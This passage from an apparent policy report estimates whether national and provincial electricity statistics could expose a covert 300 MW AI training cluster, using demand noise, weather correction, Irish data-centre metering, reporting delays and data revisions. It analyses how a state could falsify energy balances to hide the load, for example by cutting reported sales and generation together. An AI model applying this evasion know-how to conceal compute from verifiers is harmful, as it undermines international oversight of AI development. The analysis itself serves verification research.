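σ = √(sum of squared deviations / (10 − 2)) = √(36,440 / 8) ≈ 67 TWh

The 2 allows for the line's level and slope, which come from the same ten figures. The result is 1.7% of 2025 sales, about 26 times the cluster's yearly use.

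Ten years of data give only a rough estimate, and the true value could easily be a quarter higher or lower. Nearly 40% of the sum of squares comes from 2020, the first year of the pandemic. But a verifier who added average growth to last year's sales instead of using the line would have a larger typical error, 89 TWh.

A fitted line also hides part of the cluster's load, because that load pulls the line upward. If the cluster ran only in the last of the ten years, 65% of its load would appear as a deviation from the line that year. If it ran for the last three years, only 13% would appear as a deviation in the final year. A verifier can avoid this by fitting the line only to years before the suspected start and extending it forward, but the typical error for the next year is then about a fifth larger.

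### Twelve systems compared

The same calculation works for Texas, Virginia and New Hampshire from 2015 to 2024, and for Ireland from 2016 to 2025. The Texas figures come from EIA's *State Energy Data System 2023* and, for 2024, from EIA's *Texas Electricity Profile 2024* (2025). The Virginia figures come from EIA's *State Energy Data System 2024*, and the New Hampshire figures come from a matching EIA table. The Irish figures are metered consumption published by the Central Statistics Office (CSO).

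China used 10,368 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the Hangzhou government's *China's total power use exceeds 10 trillion kWh in 2025* (2026). Demand grew by 5.0% that year, below the average of 6.6% a year over the five-year plan that ended in 2025. Both growth rates come from a China Electricity Council report, which Webull reproduces in *Electricity consumption is expected to increase by 5%-6% year-on-year in 2026*. The difference of 1.6 percentage points is about 158 TWh, which gives the scale of yearly swings, though it is a single year's deviation and not a typical one.

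For the other systems in the table, the deviation is assumed to be 2% of demand. The five calculated values run from 1.2% in New Hampshire to 2.4% in Texas, so 2% is a reasonable guess, though it may be too low for Chinese provinces where demand is growing quickly. The totals for India, Iceland and the provinces are approximate. Each cell in the last three columns gives the load's share of yearly demand, then the ratio of the load to the yearly deviation.

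| System | Demand (TWh a year) | Deviation (TWh) | 100 MW | 300 MW | 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10,368 | 158 (2025 only) | 0.008%; 0.006 | 0.03%; 0.02 | 0.08%; 0.06 |
| United States | 4,058 | 67 | 0.02%; 0.01 | 0.06%; 0.04 | 0.2%; 0.13 |
| India | about 1,700 | 34 (assumed) | 0.05%; 0.03 | 0.15%; 0.08 | 0.5%; 0.26 |
| France | 451 | 9 (assumed) | 0.2%; 0.10 | 0.6%; 0.29 | 1.9%; 0.97 |
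| Ireland | 33 | 0.61 | 2.7%; 1.4 | 8.0%; 4.3 | 27%; 14 |
| Iceland | about 20 | 0.4 (assumed) | 4.4%; 2.2 | 13%; 6.6 | 44%; 22 |
| Guangdong (large province) | about 900 | 18 (assumed) | 0.1%; 0.05 | 0.3%; 0.15 | 1.0%; 0.49 |
| Hubei (medium province) | about 300 | 6 (assumed) | 0.3%; 0.15 | 0.9%; 0.44 | 2.9%; 1.5 |
| Hainan (small province) | about 50 | 1 (assumed) | 1.8%; 0.9 | 5.3%; 2.6 | 18%; 8.8 |
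| Texas | 505 | 12 | 0.2%; 0.07 | 0.5%; 0.21 | 1.7%; 0.71 |
| Virginia | 138 | 3.2 | 0.6%; 0.28 | 1.9%; 0.83 | 6.3%; 2.8 |
| New Hampshire | 10.9 | 0.13 | 8.0%; 6.8 | 24%; 20 | 80%; 68 |

At a ratio of 2, the verifier has an even chance of detecting the cluster in a given year if the alarm threshold is twice the noise. The 300 MW cluster exceeds that ratio in Ireland, Iceland, Hainan and New Hampshire, and falls well short of it in every system that uses more than 300 TWh a year. In China, the cluster's annual consumption would equal a little over two hours of national consumption. Even a 1,000 MW site, about the size of the largest data centers now operating, would add less to demand than a typical yearly deviation in France or Texas.

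At a noise level of 2%, the 300 MW cluster has a 50% chance of being detected in a system of about 66 TWh. The chance reaches 95% only when the system is smaller than about 36 TWh.

Size is only part of the explanation. New Hampshire uses a third as much electricity as Ireland, but its deviation is only about a fifth as large. Its sales stayed between 10.6 and 11.2 TWh in every year from 2005 to 2024, so any new industrial customer would stand out. Irish demand has grown by a third since 2015, at an uneven pace. In Iceland, a few aluminum smelters use most of the electricity, and a production cut at one of them could easily reduce demand by more than a covert cluster would add.

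The American totals also leave out electricity that factories and other sites generate for themselves. In Texas this came to 37.9 TWh in 2024, as much as fourteen 300 MW clusters would use. Electricity from a cluster's own power plant would be counted in that figure only if the cluster reported it.

### How statisticians remove the weather

Weather explains part of the deviation, so a verifier doesn't have to treat all of it as noise. Heating and cooling are the largest uses of electricity in American homes, and EIA notes that the amounts vary from year to year with the weather. Electricity sales to American households rose by 90 TWh in 2018 and fell by 59 TWh in 2023, a drop equal to the yearly use of 22 clusters.

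Weather normalization starts with degree days. If the average temperature on some day is 5 °C and the statistician assumes that people heat their homes below 18 °C, the day counts as 13 heating degree days. Cooling degree days measure heat above a threshold in the same way. The IEA (2021), the International Energy Agency, plots French electricity use against temperature in its training slides and describes heating and cooling needs as rising in a straight line with degree days when one looks at a whole country. That makes the effect easy to include in a regression:

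demand = base level + trend + b₁ × heating degree days + b₂ × cooling degree days + b₃ × calendar + b₄ × economic activity + residual

The statistician estimates the coefficients from past data and uses b₁ and b₂ to calculate what demand would have been in normal weather, while the verifier looks at the residual.

Suppose a country uses 450 TWh a year, and a normal winter has 2,000 heating degree days, each of which adds 0.025 TWh. Heating then accounts for 50 TWh. A mild winter with 1,840 degree days lowers demand by 4 TWh, which the statistician adds back. If the true effect of a degree day is 10% larger than the estimate, the corrected figure is wrong by 0.4 TWh. The same mistake would cause no error in a normal winter, and the error grows the further a winter is from normal.

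The calendar term matters at this scale because a leap year has one extra day, making it 0.27% longer than an ordinary year. That day's demand is about 28 TWh in China and 11 TWh in the United States, far more than the cluster uses in a year. In France it is 1.2 TWh, nearly half the cluster's annual use.

A regression on ten yearly totals can't estimate this many coefficients precisely, so statisticians use daily or monthly data. Ten years of daily data give thousands of data points, but they reduce the error of the yearly total only to the extent that the daily errors are independent. Suppose the model is typically off by 2% on a given day. If the errors were independent from day to day, they would mostly cancel, and the yearly total would be off by about 0.1%. If they persist for a month at a time, the year contains only about twelve independent errors, and the total is off by about 0.6%.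 The error from an unexpected recession can last all year, and averaging over the year doesn't reduce it.

Removing the weather would also leave most of the American deviation in place. Household sales have a typical deviation of 28 TWh from their own trend line, and sales to all other customers have a typical deviation of 63 TWh from theirs. Household use is a crude stand-in for weather-sensitive demand, since offices use heating and cooling too. But even a verifier who could predict household use perfectly would face noise 24 times the cluster's load. Much of that noise comes from the drop in 2020 and the growth in commercial demand since then, which the model can remove only if its economic data are good.

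Comparing mild months can help detection more than using a better model. January electricity sales to American households rose by 10 TWh from 2024 to 2025 and then fell by 7 TWh the next year. In April, when people need little heating or cooling, sales rose by 2.6 TWh and then by 1.0 TWh. A training cluster uses nearly the same amount every month, about 0.22 TWh, so it is easiest to detect when weather affects demand least. The United States is still far too large for this method to expose the cluster, but it could help in a country the size of Ireland.

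### How exact the corrected figures are

RTE, the company that runs France's high-voltage grid, publishes one of the clearest corrected series, adjusting national demand for both weather and calendar effects. Its *Perspectives pour le système électrique pour l'hiver 2025-2026* (2025) reports about 450 TWh for 2024, up 0.7%, and its *Bilan électrique 2025* (2026) reports 451 TWh for 2025, up 0.4%. Corrected demand therefore grew by about 3 TWh in 2024 and 2 TWh in 2025, and a 300 MW cluster starting up in either year would have roughly doubled the growth.

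That doesn't mean a verifier could predict French demand to within 2 or 3 TWh. In January, RTE (2026) had put the weather-corrected total at 449 TWh, about 2 TWh below the later figure. Both years were also unusually quiet. RTE finds that corrected demand has stayed about 6% below its 2014–2019 level for three years, a gap of nearly 29 TWh, or the demand of eleven clusters. Weather correction doesn't remove that kind of change, so a verifier would have had to predict how far industry would cut back when energy prices rose.

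RTE's assessment of the drop in demand, made while it was happening, indicates how accurate a grid operator's estimates can be in difficult times. RTE (2022) estimated that demand at normal temperatures was 5 to 7% below the earlier average from the start of October to mid-November 2022. Some of that range may reflect real changes over the six weeks rather than error in the estimate. Still, the range amounts to plus or minus 1% of demand, which for France is 4.5 TWh over a year.

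Average temperature is a poor substitute for degree days, because a cold January and a hot July both raise demand but offset each other in a yearly average. French data for 2025 also show this. *Bilan électrique synthétique 2025* (2026), from Enedis, which runs most of the country's local networks, records an average temperature of 13.5 °C, 0.8 °C above normal and 0.2 °C warmer than in 2024, yet consumption on Enedis' networks rose by 1.1%.

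National totals without weather correction also rose by 1.1%, to 432.7 TWh, in the RTE real-time data that Energethique compiled. The difference between this growth rate and the corrected rate of 0.4% is about 3 TWh, slightly more than the cluster uses. Part of this difference may have nothing to do with weather, because the two totals, which are 18 TWh apart, cover different things.

Correcting for weather can also make the unexplained part of a change in demand larger. The UK government's *Energy Trends June 2026* (2026) reports that British households used 1.6% more energy of all forms, including gas, in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, although the weather was warmer. Adjusting for the warmer weather would make the rise larger than 1.6%. In a year like that, a verifier might suspect a hidden load when only people's ordinary habits had changed.

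Comparing neighboring regions is another way to remove the effect of weather, since a heat wave usually affects them alike. *Certificates without Electrons* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) uses a similar method to look for AI's effects on American grids. It matches areas near data centers with similar areas elsewhere, then compares how each group changed after the release of large AI models. For electricity prices, it first estimates and removes the shifts in demand caused by weather and industrial output.

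Golden and colleagues find that fossil-fuel generation near the data centers rose by hundreds of GWh. Elsewhere they put the increase on the order of terawatt-hours, but they equate it to the yearly use of 45,000 households, or about 0.5 TWh. That is less than the 0.876 TWh that a 100 MW site uses in a year, so the method can apparently detect quite small loads. But they knew where the data centers were and when the models came out, and a verifier searching for a covert cluster would know neither. If the state also put part of the cluster in the comparison region, the difference between the two regions would shrink.

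### China's hot summers

Similar weather effects are enormous in absolute terms in China because the country uses so much electricity. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, lists prolonged high temperatures among the reasons electricity use grew in 2025, along with a strong economy and more electric equipment in homes, but it doesn't say how much of the growth came from the heat.

Chinese demand grew by about 494 TWh over the year. On average, two days' share of that growth equaled the cluster's yearly use. If hot weather caused a tenth of the growth, that would be 49 TWh, the yearly use of nearly 19 clusters. A summer quarter with demand 1% above normal would add about 26 TWh, the yearly use of ten clusters.

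The China Electricity Council expects China's electricity demand to grow by 5 to 6% in 2026. The two ends of that range differ by about 104 TWh, enough to supply a continuous load of about 12,000 MW for a year. The range isn't a confidence interval, but if an industry body with detailed domestic data can't give a narrower forecast, a foreign verifier is unlikely to predict national demand to within a few TWh.

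Even the best corrected national figure would be of little use in China. For the 300 MW cluster to reach a ratio of 2 there, the noise would have to fall to 1.3 TWh, or 0.013% of demand, and no correction for temperature and economic activity comes close to that.

### The comparison after correction

The French figures suggest that noise after correction is about 1% of demand in a disturbed period. In a calm period, 0.5% seems possible, but not much less, because RTE's corrected figure changed by 0.4% within about a month. Applying these two values to the 300 MW cluster in other countries favors the verifier, because it assumes that every country's demand can be modeled as well as France's.

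| System | Ratio before correction | Ratio with noise of 1% | Ratio with noise of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| United States | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| India | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Guangdong | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Texas | 0.21 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| France | 0.29 | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| Hubei | 0.44 | 0.88 | 1.8 |
| Virginia | 0.83 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Hainan | 2.6 | 5.3 | 11 |
| Ireland | 4.3 | 8.0 | 16 |

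Correcting for weather makes the most difference for systems in the middle of the table. If the correction leaves noise of 1%, the cluster has at least an even chance of detection in systems of up to about 131 TWh, twice the limit without correction. If it leaves 0.5%, the limit rises to about 263 TWh, so the cluster would probably be detected in Virginia and would have close to an even chance of detection in Hubei. National totals for the United States, India and China remain useless for finding it.

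Larger clusters don't change this much. Plan A's median cluster, which would draw 750 MW with chips from 2028, would have a ratio of 2.9 in a country the size of France with noise of 0.5%, and 0.13 in China.

### What Ireland's metered data centers show

Ireland is the best available test because it measures data-center consumption separately and its total consumption is small enough for data centers to affect it noticeably. According to the CSO, data centers consumed 1.24 TWh in 2015, or 5% of the metered total. In 2025 they consumed 7.66 TWh, or 23%, an average load of about 875 MW. Over the same period, consumption by all other customers rose from 23.4 to 25.3 TWh.

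A verifier with only the national totals could have noticed this growth, though not immediately. A line fitted to the totals for 2015 to 2019 rises by 0.52 TWh a year, and the totals typically deviate from it by 0.32 TWh. The table extends that line beyond 2019.

| Year | Metered total (TWh) | Extended line (TWh) | Difference (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 27.1 | 27.3 | −0.3 |
| 2021 | 28.5 | 27.9 | +0.6 |
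| 2022 | 29.8 | 28.4 | +1.4 |
| 2023 | 30.6 | 28.9 | +1.7 |
| 2024 | 31.9 | 29.4 | +2.5 |
| 2025 | 33.0 | 29.9 | +3.1 |

A line based on five years of data becomes less certain the further it is extended. Allowing for that, the difference first exceeds twice the noise in 2022, when data centers were using about 1.8 TWh more than their own earlier trend implied, equivalent to an unexpected continuous load of about 210 MW. So in a country of this size, an unexpected load somewhat smaller than the reference cluster became visible in national totals within three years, without any weather correction.

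A verifier couldn't have told from the totals what the extra load was. New housing or a pharmaceutical plant could have explained it, and the declared data centers would have been the obvious explanation.

The separate series is more valuable as a way to subtract declared data centers from the national total. Over 2016 to 2025, Ireland's total consumption deviates from its trend by 0.61 TWh in a typical year, but consumption by customers other than data centers deviates by only 0.30 TWh. Subtracting the metered data centers therefore halves the noise. The ratio of a hidden site's annual consumption to the typical deviation rises from 1.4 to 2.9 for a 100 MW site and from 4.3 to 8.8 for a 300 MW site. In 2025, consumption by the other customers grew by 0.39 TWh, and a hidden 100 MW site among them would have more than tripled that growth.

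Quarterly figures lead to much the same conclusion. CSO's *Increase of 1% in residential metered electricity consumption in 2025* shows that household use in the same quarter varied by roughly 190 to 300 GWh across the years 2021 to 2025. A 100 MW site uses about 219 GWh in a quarter, which is within that range, while a 300 MW site uses 657 GWh, well above it.

All this depends on the hidden site being counted among the other customers. Data centers aren't labeled in the data CSO receives, so its statisticians look for them by searching for the names of known operators, reading industry reports and investigating customers with high consumption. A covert site under an unfamiliar name would probably be counted with the other customers at first. If the statisticians noticed its consumption and correctly identified it as a data center, they would move it into the data center series, which grew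 by 0.69 TWh in 2025, and it would attract much less attention there.

### New demand makes the noise larger

Commercial electricity demand grew more in Virginia than in any other American state between 2019 and 2023, according to an EIA analysis that RBN Energy summarizes. The EIA's sales figures for Virginia don't list data centers separately, unlike the CSO's figures for Ireland. Virginia's total sales were almost flat from 2008 to 2017, with a typical deviation of 1.8 TWh, so a 300 MW cluster's annual use would have been 1.5 times the deviation. From 2015 to 2024 the deviation was 3.2 TWh, and the cluster's use would have been 0.83 times that. Between 2020 and 2024, sales grew by 5.2 TWh a year, equivalent to adding two 300 MW clusters every year.

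Extending the flat decade's trend line to 2024 gives a figure 24 TWh below Virginia's electricity use that year. Declared data centers probably explain most of that gap, and a covert cluster would be about a tenth of its size. To have an even chance of finding the cluster, the verifier would have to account for the 24 TWh with an error of no more than about 5%.

Growth is uneven, so a new load would be conspicuous in some places. According to the same analysis, commercial demand rose by 42 TWh between 2019 and 2023 in the ten states where it grew most and fell by 28 TWh in the other forty, an average fall of 0.7 TWh per state. A cluster billed as a commercial customer in one of those forty states would have turned that average fall into a rise of 1.9 TWh. But the cluster might also have replaced demand that was disappearing for other reasons, and a verifier who looked only at the state's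 total would then have seen little change.

A verifier can no longer rely on national demand staying flat. EIA's *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again* reports that generation was relatively flat from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s and grew by 2.8% in 2025. That added about 121 TWh, but sales rose by only 83 TWh. Self-supply, losses, trade and the timing of bills could account for the difference of about 38 TWh, which is fourteen times the cluster's use.

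A cluster that paid its bills would most likely be counted as a commercial customer. Electricity sales to commercial customers were 23.7 TWh higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, which is equivalent to about 5,400 MW of continuous load, or 18 clusters.

Forecasters can't yet predict this growth closely enough to help detect a cluster. BIC Magazine reports an EIA forecast that American electricity sales would grow by 2.2% in 2025. The preliminary result was 2.1%. That is an excellent forecast by ordinary standards, but the difference is almost as much electricity as two clusters would use in a year. The same forecast put demand growth on the main Texas grid at 11% a year in 2025 and 2026. If that rate were off by a tenth of its value, the error would be about 5 TWh.

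Longer-range forecasts are less certain. In January 2026 the EIA forecast that the United States would consume 4,364 TWh of electricity in 2027 (DiSavino, 2026, *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027*). A later edition of the forecast, covered in SEJ's *US Power Use To Beat Record Highs In 2026 And 2027*, raised this to 4,399 TWh. The increase of 35 TWh equals the annual consumption of thirteen clusters.

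Data centers account for a large part of this uncertainty. The Congressional Research Service reports that American data centers used 176 TWh in 2023 and cites projections that this could double or triple by 2028. The difference between doubling and tripling is 176 TWh, as much as 67 clusters would use in a year. Demand is also growing fast from other sources. In China, electricity use for charging vehicles grew by 48.8% in 2025 and use by information and software services grew by 17.0%, according to figures from the country's energy administration republished by GMTEight. A sector that uses 100 TWh and grows by 17% adds six clusters' worth of demand in one year.

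Subtracting the consumption of declared data centers, as the Irish series allows, would remove much of this noise, but few countries measure it well enough. *Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers* (Wang, Han and Wei, 2025) cites estimates of global data-center consumption in 2020 that range from 196 to 1,200 TWh. Some data centers share a meter with the rest of a building, so even the utility can't easily separate their use.

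China has two large grid companies that could in principle keep a uniform register. But Wang and colleagues find that several agencies approve data centers there, often before the grid companies are involved. When a site asks for a connection, the grid company relies on the operator's declared power demand and lacks details such as the number of server racks. The European Union has required large data centers, currently those of 500 kW and above, to report their energy use since 2024. This gives a verifier there reported figures to subtract, but the reports are not linked directly to the sites' electricity meters.

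## Late, revised and state-produced electricity figures

The ratios in the previous section compare the cluster with complete yearly totals, as if those totals were prompt and exact. A verifier who wants to interrupt a training run has only the figures available during the run, and must decide how much to trust them.

### What comes out, and how late

The fastest figures come from the United States. According to *Hourly Electric Grid Monitor reports new information on U.S. electricity demand*, EIA collects hourly data from 65 balancing authorities, the organizations that match supply and demand on each part of the grid. EIA publishes each hour's demand within the next hour, generation a day later, and flows between neighboring authorities two days later (EIA, 2020). For the largest authorities, it also publishes demand by sub-region after one or two days.

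*EIA Form 930*, Catalyst Cooperative's guide to the hourly data, explains that a balancing authority calculates demand by subtracting the net flow to its neighbors from the metered output of its power plants. The calculation doesn't use customers' meters, so hourly demand would still include the covert cluster if a utility left it out of its sales reports, as long as the electricity came from plants the authority meters.

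But the hourly data are rough. Catalyst Cooperative gives the example of one authority that reports receiving 100 megawatt-hours from a neighbor that reports sending only 50. The cluster uses 300 megawatt-hours each hour. The data also omit most generators on local networks and don't separate demand by customer class, and EIA warns that it can be hard to distinguish the effect of an unusual event from that of the weather. In March 2020 PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia, reported within days that the pandemic had lowered its evening peak about 5% below what it expected. That 5% is several thousand megawatts, more than ten times the cluster's load.

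Sales figures take longer. EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) reported August figures on October 23, 53 days after the month ended. The monthly figures come from a sample of about 450 utilities and other sellers. Gorski, Brown and Aniti (2024) say the sample accounts for over 80% of sales, and EIA estimates the rest, partly from each utility's past sales. If the cluster bought its electricity from a small utility outside the sample, the monthly totals could miss it until the yearly survey, which covers all 3,400 sellers. EIA starts collecting each year's survey data the following January and publishes it in October. A load that began in January 2027 might therefore not appear until October 2028, when a 2.6 TWh jump in a small utility's sales would be hard to overlook.

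China publishes monthly electricity totals much sooner than detailed figures. The National Bureau of Statistics releases generation figures for the country and each province around the middle of the following month, except that it combines January and February in one release. The National Energy Administration publishes consumption by broad customer class at about the same time. Provincial energy balances, which a verifier needs to compare supply with use, appear in yearbooks that usually come out more than a year after the period they cover.

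The IEA and Ember, a think tank that compiles electricity data, put national figures into a common format, which makes countries easier to compare. Both rely mainly on what national authorities publish or submit, so they rarely have an independent measurement of a country's demand.

| Figures | Publisher | Finest detail | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hourly demand | EIA | Balancing authority, some sub-regions | 1 hour to 2 days |
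| US monthly sales | EIA | State and customer class | About 8 weeks |
| US monthly plant output | EIA | Individual power plant | About 8 weeks |
| US yearly sales survey | EIA | Individual utility | 9 months after the year ends |
| China monthly generation | National Bureau of Statistics | Province and type of plant | 2 to 3 weeks |
| China monthly consumption | National Energy Administration | Country and broad customer class | 2 to 3 weeks |
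| China energy yearbook | National Bureau of Statistics | Province and fuel | More than a year |
| Monthly compilations | IEA, Ember | Country and type of plant | Weeks to months |
| Yearly energy balances | IEA | Country, fuel and sector | 1 to 2 years for many countries |

The table has no row for declared data centers because neither country regularly publishes their metered consumption. Maksimov's *Information Is Power* describes a voluntary EIA pilot survey of 196 operators in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, D.C. A mandatory national survey is only a stated intention. Companies' own reports don't fill the gap. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of 13 major operators of AI data centers, in which only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers' electricity use separately from the rest of the company's.

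### Could the run end first?

At the speed assumed earlier, the 300 MW cluster passes 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 hours and 10²⁶ in under two weeks. Runs of that size would end before any monthly figure appeared, and only hourly data could show them in progress.

A run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about four months, so one that started on January 1 would end in early May. By then, a verifier using American sales data would have figures for January and February, and one using Chinese generation data would have figures for January to March. The cluster would have used 0.42 TWh in the first two months. The final yearly figures would come out long after the run, in October of the following year for American sales.

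A verifier relying on national electricity totals would wait weeks or months for the figures to be published, but years for data center growth to stand out from the noise. Even in Ireland, that growth took three years to show clearly.

Late figures can't stop the first forbidden training runs, and the state keeps the resulting models. But they can still lead inspectors to the cluster during its fifth or tenth run, and a state that expects to be exposed after two years may decide not to build the cluster. The state would also need to test the site before the first long run, which gives the verifier a little more time.

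### Revisions larger than the cluster

Early figures also change. EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2026) says that new monthly data are usually preliminary and likely to be revised a month later. The first yearly totals are usually preliminary too.

In June 2025, EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2025) put American electricity sales for 2024 at 3,962 TWh. The final figure in EIA's *United States Electricity Profile 2024* (2025) is 3,975 TWh. The 13 TWh revision is only 0.3% of sales, but it is five times the cluster's yearly use. The figure for generation rose by about 5 TWh between the same two publications.

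If revisions to the first two months of a year were of the same relative size, they would total about 2 TWh, compared with the 0.42 TWh the cluster had used. By the autumn, revisions could easily remove a suspicious rise that a verifier had found in the spring, or create a new one.

Final figures can also be off by more than one cluster's consumption. Under the revision policy in EIA's *Technical notes*, staff consider changing final data if the correction would be at least 1% at the national level, and the responsible director decides whether to make smaller corrections. One percent of annual American electricity sales is 40 TWh, which is what 15 clusters use in a year.

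Chinese figures change by similar amounts. The National Energy Administration first reported consumption of 9,852 TWh for 2024. A year later, it reported 10,368 TWh for 2025 and growth of 5.0%, which implies a 2024 total of about 9,874 TWh. Either the statisticians raised the 2024 figure by about 22 TWh, more than eight clusters would use in a year, or they changed what it covers.

Coverage matters even more in the monthly data, because the National Bureau of Statistics collects monthly generation only from companies above a revenue threshold. For 2024, its monthly series added up to 9,418 TWh, while its yearly total for all producers was 10,087 TWh. The 669 TWh difference includes generation from small plants and rooftop solar panels. So a verifier can't simply subtract Chinese consumption from the monthly generation figures and look for a surplus. Leaving a cluster out of consumption would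 make generation look too high, but the 2024 monthly figures fall short of consumption by 434 TWh, about 165 times the cluster's use.

### Losses and statistical differences

If a utility omits the cluster from its sales, the missing energy should enlarge the statistical difference. In the United States this has no line of its own. EIA calculates "losses and unaccounted for" as generation plus imports, minus exports and all recorded use. For 2024, in TWh and with the preliminary figures, that gives

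4,304 + 33 − 19 − 3,962 − 136 = 220

Here 136 TWh is direct use, meaning electricity that factories and other sites generate and use themselves. An omitted cluster would raise the leftover from 220 to about 223 TWh. But the same calculation with final figures for generation, sales and direct use gives 212 TWh, so ordinary revisions changed the leftover about three times as much as the cluster would. Monthly comparisons are less reliable, because utilities read and bill many meters partway through the month, so the sales and generation that EIA reports for a given month may not cover the same days.

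For individual American states, the leftover is misleadingly labelled as trade with other states. OK Energy Today's *Half of the states produce more electricity than they can use* (2024) explains that EIA calculates this trade by subtracting sales, direct use, foreign exports and estimated losses from generation. The result for Pennsylvania was 83.4 TWh in 2023. If a 300 MW site there had used Pennsylvanian electricity but appeared in no sales report, the figure would have risen to 86.0 TWh, because the site's consumption would have been counted as exports to other states. Metered flows between balancing authorities could in principle contradict the figure, but many authorities cover several states, so their borders don't match state borders.

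China reports that its grid loses between 4 and 5% of the electricity it carries, or roughly 410 to 520 TWh at 2025 demand. The cluster would add 0.025 percentage points to the loss rate. Official totals also differ widely. The annual generation figure for 2024 exceeds the energy administration's consumption figure by 235 TWh, although Chinese consumption figures already include grid losses and China trades little electricity with its neighbors. The most likely explanation is that the agencies behind the two figures count small producers differently.

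| Quantity | TWh a year | Multiple of the cluster's 2.63 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| US generation in 2024, revision | about 5 | 2 |
| US sales in 2024, revision | 13 | 5 |
| China's consumption in 2024, apparent revision | about 22 | 8 |
| US threshold for reconsidering final sales | 40 | 15 |
| US losses and unaccounted for, 2024 | 212 to 220 | 81 to 84 |
| China's generation minus consumption, 2024 | 235 | 89 |
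| China's grid losses, at 4 to 5% | 410 to 520 | 160 to 200 |

A constant error would matter little, because the verifier is looking for a change. If losses were 220 TWh every year, a rise to 223 would be noticeable. The size of the revisions is a better guide to how large a change the verifier could miss, and in both countries the revisions exceed the cluster's electricity use.

### Provinces that don't add up to the country

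China's provincial energy figures have long disagreed with the national ones. *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2012) calculated the country's 2010 emissions from both national and provincial energy statistics. The provincial total was 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide higher, a difference roughly equal to Japan's emissions. If the whole gap had come from coal burned in power stations, it would have corresponded to about 1,500 TWh of electricity.

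The true gap for electricity must be far smaller, since most of the disagreement was about coal, which changes hands many times and isn't metered. Two companies run nearly all of China's grid and meter the electricity that crosses provincial borders. But one cluster could stand out only if the provincial sum matched the national total to within 0.025%. A mismatch of 0.1% is 10 TWh, as much electricity as four clusters use.

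The comparison is also weak if both totals come from the same grid-company records, because the cluster is then either in both or in neither, and the gap between them doesn't change. In that case, comparing them helps a verifier only if officials altered one total and forgot to alter the other.

### Which figures a state would have to change

The suspected state usually compiles the statistics itself, though some countries have legal safeguards. EIA's *Electric Power Annual 2023* (2024) notes that no other officer of the American government has to approve EIA's data. EIA also checks new reports by computer against each respondent's history and telephones respondents about values outside the expected range. But even an independent agency depends on what utilities and power plants report, and many countries have no such agency.

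A state as large as China may not need to falsify its electricity figures, because the cluster's demand would be hard to detect even in accurate national totals. Falsification becomes useful in a small country or province, where accurate figures would reveal the load.

The table adds a 300 MW site, supplied by local plants, to the imaginary province from the first section, which generates 50 TWh a year. It leaves out the small extra loss in the wires.

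| TWh a year | Before the site | Honest figures | Sales omitted | Sales and generation both reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 50 | 52.63 | 52.63 | 50 |
| Imports | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sales | 49.6 | 52.23 | 49.6 | 49.6 |
| Exports | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Losses | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Statistical difference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.03 | 0.4 |

Omitting only the sales makes the statistical difference more than seven times as large, which a verifier would notice in a province of this size. If officials subtract 2.63 TWh from both sides, the balance looks exactly as it did before the site existed, so checks within the balance cannot reveal the omission.

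Officials who understate generation also have to change the records that support it. Suppose a coal plant generates 10 TWh a year at 40% efficiency. If it reports its true coal use but 2.63 TWh less output, its efficiency appears to drop to 29%, which any engineer would question. Officials could cut the reported coal use by about a million tonnes, but they would then have to adjust the figures of the mine, the railway or the port. They would have to lower the utility's reported income too, or its accounts would show payments for electricity it didn't report selling.

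Spreading the false entries among many plants makes them harder to notice. Across coal plants generating 5,000 TWh, about the scale of China's, the reported average efficiency would fall only from 40% to 39.98%. But either hundreds of plants have to file false reports, or a ministry has to edit the national total, which then no longer matches the plants' own records. Editing the total involves far fewer people and is safe as long as outsiders don't have the plant records.

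Figures are harder to falsify once they are published, because a verifier can keep a copy of each release. If officials later remove the cluster's demand, the verifier will have two versions of the same month's figures. A second version proves little by itself, though, because agencies also make innocent corrections. The EIA, for example, published final plant data for 2024 in September 2025 and released the files again in January 2026 (EIA 2026). A state that falsifies its figures from the cluster's first day does not need to revise them later to hide the cluster.

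### What outsiders can still check

The suspected state does not control the customs records of countries that export fuel to it. Those records would include any coal it imported for the cluster, or the roughly half a billion cubic meters of gas a year that an efficient gas plant would need instead. They would be of little help with China, which burns more than four billion tonnes of coal a year, most of it its own. Stockpiles also make it harder to infer fuel use from imports. Coal stockpiles at American power plants fell by about 6 million tons in August 2026, according to the EIA.

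The cluster would also be hard to detect from a large country's total emissions. Coal plants supplying it would emit about 2.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 0.16% of the 1,537 million tonnes that American power plants emitted in 2024. Satellites can't measure national emissions that precisely, but they are better at monitoring a single plant. If a plant reported as idle gives off heat and smoke all year, the report is easy to question. It is much harder to question a report that a plant is running at 60% of capacity when it is actually running at 80%.

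If the state imports electricity, the neighboring country that supplies it also has a meter on the line. The state would need that country's help to falsify the import figure, or would have to hide how the electricity was used after it arrived. Foreign suppliers of transformers, gas turbines and cooling equipment may also have sales records. These records are more useful for finding possible sites than for estimating how much electricity a site uses, and they are of little use if the state makes its own equipment.

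### How reliable Chinese electricity data have been

Economists have generally treated electricity figures as among the more trustworthy Chinese statistics. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable, Li Keqiang, then party leader of Liaoning province and later prime minister, said in 2007 that he watched electricity use, rail freight and bank loans because GDP figures were unreliable. Jeremy Wallace (2016), in *Juking the Stats?*, compared provincial GDP growth with electricity growth and found that GDP growth exceeded electricity growth by more in years when provincial leaders changed office. He took this as a sign that officials inflate GDP when their careers are at stake. The argument works only if they don't inflate electricity figures to the same extent.

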